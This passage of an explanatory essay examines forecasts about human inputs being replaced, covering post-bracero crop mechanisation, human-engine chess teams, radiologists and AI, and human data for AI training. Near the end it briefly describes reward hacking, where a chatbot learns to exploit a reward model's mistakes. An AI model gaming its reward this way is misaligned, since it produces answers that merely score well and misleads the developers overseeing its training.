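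The strawberry forecast was wrong for almost the opposite reason to the tomato forecast. The University of California correctly assumed that strawberries would go on needing about the same amount of hand labour per pound, but it expected the workers to disappear and the industry to become much smaller. Production fell by 22 percent in 1965, but growers found other workers, and by 1968 it was well above its 1964 level. Small growers sponsored braceros for permanent residence. Large growers divided their land into tenant farms, as the university had forecast. The sharecroppers on these farms received half the revenue and hired their own pickers, many of them in the country illegally.

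White asparagus came closest to what the tomato growers had feared. Cutters had to dig each spear out of a mound, and their piece rate rose by 20 percent in 1965 and another 25 percent in 1966. Canneries used 63 million pounds of California's white asparagus in 1964 and 12 million in 1967, and by 1970 production was insignificant. Taiwan had begun exporting the same product at a lower price. Its share of West Germany's canned asparagus imports rose from 1 percent in 1964 to 95 percent in 1971, while the American share fell from 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The asparagus harvester built in 1951 seems to have worked about as well as the early tomato harvesters, so foreign competition probably mattered as much as how well the machine worked. Runsten and LeVeen think California might have mechanised the crop within a few years if Taiwan had not entered the market.

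Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises two studies of other crops. In Michigan, farmers planted fewer pickling cucumbers in 1965 and 1966, then more in 1967 as they adopted a mechanical harvester. A study by Wise estimated that production of winter melons, which had no mechanical harvester, fell by 23 percent, while wages rose by 67 percent and many more Americans were employed. Officials had expected this everywhere. Melon prices rose by only 6 percent, which suggests that growers had little room to pass on higher wages.

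### Induced innovation

In economics, "induced innovation" is the idea that scarcity of an input directs invention towards saving it. The tomato harvester is a poor example because it was on sale three years before the programme ended. The shortage of 1965 led growers to adopt the machine but cannot have caused its invention. Clemens and colleagues count the adoption of an existing machine as a technical advance, and their evidence is for this kind of advance.

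Earlier labour shortages may have influenced the invention. Runsten and LeVeen trace the university's interest in mechanical harvesting to shortages and strikes during the Second World War. The agricultural magazine Choices (2012) says that the expected end of the bracero programme spurred the research, but it also dates the start of that research to 1950, 14 years before the programme ended. The expected end is a more plausible reason for the crash programme of 1959. By then Hanna had been breeding tomatoes for more than ten years, and a programme started from nothing in 1959 probably would not have produced a usable plant by 1965.

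Scarcity also led to much research that did not replace hand labour. Engineers at the University of California began work on a lettuce harvester in 1962 and had a test model in the field by late 1964. It could detect which heads were ready to cut, but it was complicated and expensive and could not trim them, so growers kept their crews. A representative of the asparagus growers said in 1972 that the industry had tested more than 16 harvesting systems and expected no breakthrough in the foreseeable future. Across all horticultural crops, harvest labour hours per acre had fallen only 20 percent by 1976, according to the Center for Immigration Studies.

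Clemens and colleagues used votes in Congress to check whether the programme ended because growers no longer needed it and stopped defending it. Support fell sharply in 1963, but only among members from states that did not rely on braceros. Mechanisation may still have weakened the programme indirectly. Runsten and LeVeen point out that machines had already cut the use of braceros in cotton and sugar beets, which made the programme less important nationally.

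Runsten and LeVeen object to the word "scarcity." In their view, California was short of people willing to do hard work for very low pay, and growers turned to machines only after they lost political control over the supply of these workers. On this account, a forecaster could not have used the harvester's condition in 1961 to predict when growers would adopt it, because adoption depended on a political decision about immigration.

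## Chess players working with engines

Some forecasts about AI predict that machines will do most skilled work and people will supply the judgement that machines lack, much as people still sorted tomatoes after machines took over the picking. A popular example came from chess, where for some years a person with a computer could beat the best computers playing alone. The prediction drawn from chess made the same fixed-input assumption as forecasts of limits on growth, because it expected machines to go on needing what people added. It did not forecast such a limit itself, since chess had no shortage of players.

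### Kasparov's experiment and the 2005 tournament

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult an engine, a program that plays chess, on a PC during the game. Kasparov called this "Advanced Chess". He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the engines caught tactical mistakes for both players, which cancelled his advantage in calculation.

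In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which entrants could use any computers and any human help. (The name also refers to an unrelated game with randomised starting positions, as in TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*.) Players call a team of people and engines a "centaur". Two entries from Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

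The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who entered as "ZackS". ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76 percent of the points, and one rated 1,000 points higher should win almost every game. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat a grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

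The two winners, both amateur chess players, described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers. For each move they usually picked up to three candidates, divided the analysis between them and compared different engines' evaluations of the best lines. They were experts at running engines and knew which types of position each one misjudged. In the decisive game they used an opening that Stephen had already tried in hundreds of games between engines.

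Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human using a machine with a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, and its winner, ZackS, finished only 54th of 112 in the main stage of the series' sixth event in 2007 (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*).

### The forecast that teams would stay ahead

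In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for future work. He said in an interview reproduced by Farnam Street that a practised human with a computer would "for the most part" beat the computer alone, even though computers were much stronger than people. He wrote in the book that the top freestyle games "probably are the greatest heights chess has reached" (quoted in New Savanna, 2022), and he thought they were too deep for any machine to evaluate properly. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write about technology and work, made a similar claim about teams.

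*How To Become A Centaur* argues that the advantage of human-engine teams should last because grandmasters are good at long-term strategy and engines at calculation, so a team should beat either alone. The essay answers the objection that AI might catch up on strategy too by citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no algorithm beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorem doesn't rule out an engine that is better than its human partner at chess, which is enough to make the partner useless.

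Cowen was more cautious than many people who repeated the example. His book also raised the possibility that engines would soon be so good that a human added nothing. *What are humans still good for?*, a November 2013 post on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reports a discussion in which some engine users thought this was already true in 90-minute games, but that people still helped when they had a day for each move. The economist Arnold Kling's *Computers win the race* quotes a later remark by Cowen that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams. Kling's rule is that once a computer comes close to human ability at something, people should bet on it becoming much better within a few years. He wrote this after engines had become much better than people at chess, so chess is not a test of his rule.

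Kasparov also expected people to lose to machines permanently. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he calls the period of real competition "a tiny dot on the historical timeline" (quoted in Collins, *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*). But he repeated the lesson about process in the same book.

### When the human contribution stopped helping

The best evidence for an early advantage comes from computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), which used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by engines playing alone. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Stockfish was an imperfect judge because it spent much less time on each move than the original players had.

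Perhaps only the best teams had the advantage. In the main stage of the 2007 event, about half of the entrants let an engine play alone, and these engines took five of the ten places in the final. One of them, running on 32 processors, came first. Human help therefore did not noticeably improve an average entrant's chance of qualifying.

A 2014 tournament gives a more direct comparison. Entrants had 90 minutes each, plus 15 seconds a move, and chose before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. The table uses the results of games between centaurs and engines that Arno Nickel, the tournament director, published after 18 of the 29 rounds (Nickel 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). A draw counts as half a point.

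| Centaurs' games against engines | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| Centaur had White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaur had Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against other engines | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |

The centaurs played White more often, which gave them an advantage because White moves first. With equal numbers of games as White and Black, they would have scored about 54 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. Even this lead may be luck, since a gap as large as 24 to 13 would occur about one time in ten if centaurs and engines were equally likely to win each decisive game. The centaurs had no advantage over Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers. Some of their lead over the other engines may have come from hardware, since a centaur could use several computers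 at once.

*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) gives ratings of about 3050 for a leading engine of 2008 and about 3290 for one of 2014, a gain of about 40 points a year. At that rate, engines alone would have made up a 30-point lead from human help in less than a year.

An engine called Zor led the next large event, in 2017. Juan Molina, a regular freestyle player, calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds and published them under the name Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Zor's rating was 2600 and the best centaur with a full set of games had 2589, a difference far too small to be meaningful over 20 games. Molina also found that the organisers had recorded some centaurs as engines and some engines as centaurs. Molina still thought that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but called the choice between them "more a question of style than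 one of strength".

At these time limits, the human contribution became too small to detect sometime between 2014 and 2017. This doesn't show that it fell to zero, because the games had become a poor way to measure it. The share of games ending in draws rose from about 67 percent in the 2014 event to about 89 percent in 2017.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. If people with plenty of time can still improve on an engine's play, that should help them win these games.

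Decisive games used to be common in correspondence chess. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a correspondence player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. In the 32nd, only the player in last place won or lost more than two games, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins were awarded because one player, Aleksandr Dronov, had died. They went to the ten players who had not yet finished their games against him, and those ten shared the title because every other game was a draw.

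These results are strong evidence that even the best correspondence players can no longer use their judgement to beat others who have engines, but weaker evidence that people add nothing. Good play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a person could improve on the engine's moves without changing the result. The championship also has no engines playing alone for comparison. Organisers of engine tournaments deal with the draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, as The Spectator explains. Matches between centaurs and lone engines from such positions would better test whether people add anything.

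### Why the advantage shrank

An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. If the decisive consequence of a move comes later than that, the score can be badly wrong. Players call this the horizon effect. A person who suspected a line was promising could enter its first few moves by hand and restart the search from there.

Nickel's report on the 2014 event describes a game in which a centaur playing Black could have won with a queen check that prepared a rook sacrifice, though the benefit of the sacrifice came only about ten moves later. Black's player trusted several engines that scored the position as a draw, and missed the win. In tests after the game, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to first suggest it. When someone entered the check and the next three moves by hand, Stockfish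 found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

People could therefore help by directing the search, but faster computers and better programs left fewer positions where this mattered. Cowen's post lists three other ways to help: managing the clock, setting traps for a known engine, and looking more closely where engines disagree. He expected the last of these to remain useful longest. But as engines improved, people had to search deeper to find a serious disagreement, and it became harder to know which engine to trust.

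Suppose a player overrides an engine's move, gaining an amount g if the player is right and losing c if the engine was right. Overriding pays on average only if the player is right more often than

c / (g + c)

If g and c are equal, overriding the engine helps only if the player is right in more than half of their disagreements. A player who was right in 60 percent of disagreements with an old engine might be right in only 40 percent with a new one. The player would be as good as before, but would now do better to always accept the engine's move.

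Human involvement also has drawbacks that don't shrink as engines improve. Operating the computers takes time, and people make mistakes when entering moves. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games in the 2014 event in which an error clearly changed the result. Three of these errors were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves.

The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested how much a strong player could add to an older engine. In July 2014 he used Rybka 3, from 2008, in four games against Stockfish 5, and scored one draw and three losses. Based on the ratings, Rybka alone should have scored about 0.8 points, so Naroditsky's half point doesn't suggest that he helped, though four games are too few to be sure. In the third game he rejected a correct suggestion from Rybka and soon had a lost position. He got his draw by playing an opening that Rybka rated poorly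 and blocking the centre with pawns. Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves while still evaluating the position as better for itself.

Three years later, blocked positions of this kind were among the few weaknesses engines had left. In Ozymandias's *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion of the 2017 event, the programmer Thomas Zipproth said that calculation could now solve every other kind of problem position except fortresses (defences that hold even against a stronger force) and some endgames. These exceptions came up too rarely to matter much. Most wins came against weak opponents or from errors in opening books, the lists of prepared moves that engines follow at the start of a game. One of Zor's opponents lost by following the same 26 moves that had already lost a game four rounds earlier. A person could still help, but now by correcting the book between rounds rather than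 by using judgement during play.

### Chess and research judgement

In the essay, the correspondence player calls the game a "canary in the coal mine" for other disciplines. Research is an important case because some forecasts of AI progress assume that people will keep choosing what to work on. Chess shows that even a real contribution from skilled people can disappear within about ten years, but it's a poor guide to how long the same change would take in research.

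Chess has fixed rules, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so developers can test a change to an engine over many games and keep it if the score improves. Researchers get much less feedback on their choice of problem. A project can take months or years, and they rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen a different one. They may also disagree about whether the result was worth having. If developers have less feedback for improving AI at choosing research problems, human judgement could remain useful there for longer than it did in chess.

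The lack of a clear result also makes it harder to tell whether people are still helping. Even with exact scores from 96 games between centaurs and engines, players in 2014 could not be sure that the human gave an advantage. A laboratory that relies on its researchers' sense of which problems matter has no comparable record, so it could keep relying on that judgment long after it stopped helping, or abandon it too early.

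Some research tasks, such as making a program run faster, are closer to chess because an AI system can try many changes and measure whether each one helps. Human judgement is likely to lose its value sooner in these tasks than in choosing which problem to work on, so a forecast that treats "research" as one human input could be right about one part and wrong about the other. Direct measurements of AI systems' research judgement are better evidence on this than any comparison with chess.

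## Radiologists

According to a well-known forecast, radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, would no longer be needed within five or ten years. Ten years later, hospitals employed more radiologists than before and were struggling to find enough. Forecasters who took chess as a model had made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to go on needing human judgement.

### Hinton's forecast

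In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped start the current wave of AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. A forum commenter, in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, recalls him adding that it might take ten years, and therefore puts the deadline at November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also gives ten years as the upper limit.

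The economist Joshua Gans was at the conference and remembers no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also assumed that reading images was most of the job and that hospitals would be free to hand that work to a machine. It was riskier, too, because a shortage of radiologists would take years to reverse. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service, reports that specialist training takes 5.8 years on average and that 3.1 percent of consultants (fully trained specialists) leave each year. At that rate, a workforce with no newcomers would shrink by 27 percent in ten years, and replacing the missing doctors would take almost six more.

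Hinton partly withdrew the forecast in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support his original advice to stop training radiologists, because they would still be needed to work with the AI.

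### Jobs and pay since the forecast

The NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time radiology consultants at the end of 2025, 4.3 percent more than a year earlier. Growth had averaged 3.9 percent a year since 2020. The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the profession, estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 to provide safe care, a shortfall of 32 percent. This is not a count of advertised vacancies, and 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze during 2025, twice the share in 2024. Spending is better evidence that radiologists are scarce. The NHS paid £362 million in 2025 for overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies to read scans its own staff could not get to, about twice as much as in 2021.

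The situation in the United States is similar. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025 and that hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts, 4 percent more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015 before adjusting for inflation, though Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the national supply will grow by 26 percent over the next 30 years.

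A scan requires a technologist to operate the scanner as well as a radiologist to read the images. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) write in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Even if reading scans became free, hospitals there would still have to find more technologists before they could scan many more patients.

### Duties besides reading

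UK consultant radiologists spend 48 percent of their time reading scans and writing up the findings. They spend another 16 percent in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss patients, and 10 percent on tasks such as advising other doctors and vetting their requests for scans. The meetings take 60 percent more time than in 2015, so a part of the job that Hinton left out grew during the period his forecast covered.

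Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the gain from automating the reading. If a machine did all the reporting instantly and the other duties grew in step with the number of scans, the same radiologists could handle 1/0.52, or about 1.9 times, as many scans. Closing the College's shortfall alone would require 1.5 times the current capacity. Complex scans such as CT and MRI have been increasing by 5.9 percent a year, and at that rate they would use up the remaining gain in less than five years if the workforce stayed the same size.

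Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A reader objected in a comment below the article that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. The College's figures partly support this, since about 10 percent of UK consultants work mainly for companies that read scans remotely. Automated reading could take over most of these remote radiologists' work while hospital radiologists stayed busy.

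### Accuracy in ordinary hospitals

AI models began to beat doctors on some tests soon after Hinton spoke. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa points out that most such models look for one finding in one kind of image, so covering even a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American scans.

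A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals outside its training data. Hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers also tend to train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are the easiest cases for doctors too. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Of the developers who reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent had tested at a single hospital.

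Radiology had already had one disappointment of this kind. In the 1990s, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms improved doctors' accuracy in trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that the clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

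### Approval, insurance and payment

The FDA holds software that works alone to a stricter standard than software that assists a doctor, who still reads the scan and signs the report. Makers of assistive software need only show that it matches tools already on sale. Makers of autonomous software must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A maker that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so the products in hospitals lag behind the best available models.

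A few products have met the stricter standard. One of them, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It may be used only on adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor.

Malpractice insurers are also wary, since one faulty program could lead to many claims at once. Mousa quotes contract wording that covers only interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and one insurer has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would have to bear the risk itself or persuade the software's maker to bear it. The maker of IDx-DR accepts that risk if the clinic uses the product exactly as labeled.

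Payment rules have encouraged hospitals to add software to a radiologist's work. From 2001 to 2018 Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used the marking software. Mousa says hospitals wanting fully automatic readings would also need exceptions to normal billing practice, but doesn't estimate how much this holds them back. The evidence that payment keeps radiologists in place is therefore weaker than the evidence about approval and insurance.

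### More scans as reading gets faster

If reading a scan takes half as long, radiologists' total reading hours fall unless doctors order at least twice as many scans. Reading became faster in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT. Mousa reports that nobody lost a job. Patients' results came back in about half the time, and doctors ordered more imaging. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, which was more than enough to offset the productivity gain for X-rays. A 60 percent rise would not have offset the gain for CT, but CT use probably grew faster than average because whole-body scans of injured patients went from rare to common.

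Mousa thinks AI is now having the same effect: "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become". The UK figures don't support this explanation for the past few years, because AI has saved radiologists so little time. Three-quarters of departments use AI, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images report no change in workload. Demand still grew, which the College attributes partly to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines and more cautious doctors. The number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments in England doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed about the same.

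Some tools save time. The Star describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Others add work because someone has to review every finding the software flags and decide which are real, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

### Reading with fewer radiologists, or none

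AI has made the most progress in breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

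In a trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result. Doctors later diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's main criterion, that this rate be no more than 20 percent higher with AI.

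Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in reading work, according to the news site ecancer. The trial's design could not have saved more than 50 percent, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That cut implies that only about one mammogram in eight went to two readers, so the trial could have saved little more work unless some mammograms were not read by a radiologist at all.

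In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received EU certification for software that can clear some screening mammograms without a radiologist. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the software may close any case it classifies as clearly normal, and that at least one radiologist reads the rest. The certificate covers organised screening but not patients with symptoms. Vara says about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading, depending on how many of these it can confidently clear. Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software, so there is less evidence for this use than the Swedish trial provides for AI with a radiologist. Mammograms are also only one part of the workload, and the scans that UK radiologists are struggling to keep up with are mostly CT and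 MRI.

### What machines cannot do and what they may not do

A better model would solve the problem of the surgical staples, but an insurance policy that excludes all readings by software would still apply, however accurate the model was. Vara's software was presumably as good at recognising a normal mammogram in August 2026 as in September, when it had permission to act on the result. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, says some health leaders see regulation as the obstacle, but argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

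The technical and regulatory limits are connected, because the FDA's stricter standard for autonomous software is partly a response to doubts about how it performs on unusual scans. Trials as large as the Swedish one could reduce those doubts. Models improve and hospitals test them over years, but a regulator can lift a restriction in a single day, just as the US government ended the bracero programme. If machines have become much better by then, the need for radiologists could fall quickly. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of when machines will be able to do the work and when hospitals will be allowed to use them.

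A rule that requires a radiologist for every scan also does not set how long the radiologist spends on it. The FDA has given two tools that draft radiology reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review of a product but does not allow it to be sold. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes the first, Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the second in November. In the College's survey, only 11 percent of UK departments use AI to draft reports, and 24 percent of those say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI. If radiologists spend most of their reading time checking drafts, the number a hospital needs will depend on how long a careful check takes, even if the law still requires a doctor's signature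 on every report.

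## People who supply data to AI systems

AI systems also depend on people for the material they learn from. Since the 1980s, people have supplied hand-written rules, labelled pictures, records of expert play, ratings of answers and ordinary text. Researchers worried about the supply of each. They overcame most of these limits, though not always by automating the work, and people still did part of it in every case.

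### Cyc and hand-written knowledge

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that stored an expert's knowledge as rules. A builder interviewed the expert, wrote some rules, waited for the program to give a wrong answer, and asked the expert for another rule. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* uses the term "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" for the slowness of this process.

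Expert systems failed on problems slightly outside their specialty. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed this on a lack of general knowledge, and planned to spend about ten years writing that knowledge down by hand. In one of their examples, two sentences report that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. Readers infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. A program could infer this only if someone had entered facts such as "people must be alive to react to an event" and "news of famous people travels."

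Lenat and colleagues based their estimate of the work on a one-volume encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. If each person entered a paragraph a day, the job would take about 150 person-years. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so entering it at the same rate would take about 6,750 person-years.

Lenat and colleagues' estimate for Cyc allowed for changes in human input. In autumn 1985, each new article still needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after a few thousand articles, Cyc would need only one new entry for every ten articles, because later articles could reuse existing entries. Staff would add a fact by copying a similar one and editing it, and Cyc would increasingly suggest what to copy. If the team fell behind, it could hire more people or connect Cyc to a program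 that would read the remaining articles.

Five years later, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might finish within another five years. It was still going in 2017, when Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. The person-year total doesn't directly test the 150-year figure, which covered only the encyclopedia. But people were still writing most of the entries, although the plan had been for the program to take over much of this work.

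The bigger mistake was about the alternatives to having paid staff supply the knowledge. Lenat and colleagues had concluded that machine learning could not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of such a base the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition. Language models later learned much of this knowledge by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. People had still supplied the knowledge, but they had written it for each other. A forecast that counted only paid staff left them out, just as counting only chauffeurs left out car owners who drove themselves.

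### ImageNet and crowd workers

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted to build ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into tens of thousands of categories, for training and testing programs that recognise objects. Search engines could find candidate pictures automatically, but in the average mammal category only 26 percent of them showed the right animal. People had to check the rest. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives the original estimate of how long this would take:

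40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

The 19-year estimate is for one person working day and night. At 2,000 hours a year, the same work would take about 83 person-years. Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do it.

In the summer of 2008 Li's group discovered Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and over the next two years hired more than 25,000 people through it. ImageNet grew from no pictures in July 2008 to 3 million in December and 11 million in April 2010. By then it had about 15,000 categories, far fewer than planned, but Li's group was already preparing a public competition based on it.

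People still did the checking, and each picture took at least as much human attention as before. Some workers did not read the definitions, which caused problems with words such as "keyboard" that can also mean a rack for hanging keys. To get reliable answers, Li's group added links to reference pages and a quiz on each definition. The estimate of the work per picture was reasonable, but the limit disappeared because there turned out to be far more workers available than one university's students.

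The need for labels fell later, when developers began training models on unlabelled data first and then adjusting them with a small labelled set. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Will we run out of data?* that this method still needs some labels. They thought labelled data could still become a bottleneck because it is much harder to get than unlabelled data.

### AlphaGo Zero and human games

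Researchers working on the board game Go worried about the quality of human data as well as its quantity. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and went on to beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that a program trained to copy experts may never become much better than they are.

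Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

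loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third penalizes extreme parameter values. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. This score exaggerates the benefit of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. To isolate the effect of the training data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately and played better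 at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same basic method and design but had also learned from human games.

People still designed the program and gave it the rules, which make it easy to determine the result of every game, as in chess. Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Most human work has no comparable rule for scoring the result.

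### Human ratings and AI ratings

Chatbot developers first relied on people to score answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The reward model can grade far more answers than the raters read, but it makes mistakes, and the chatbot may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

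Another language model can also do the rating. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for R1, released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers and scored how much better one was. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000 for training the reward model.

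Human judgement still entered the process indirectly, because people wrote the instructions that told the judge, DeepSeek-V3, what to value, and the model had learned from human writing. But nobody had to compare the 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek used these ratings only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use made reward hacking worse.

### Rewards for checkable answers

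DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and programming. Developers had usually taught models to reason by giving them worked solutions from people. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) objected to this because human solutions are slow to collect and a model trained to copy them cannot discover a better way to reason. The AlphaGo Zero researchers had raised much the same objections.

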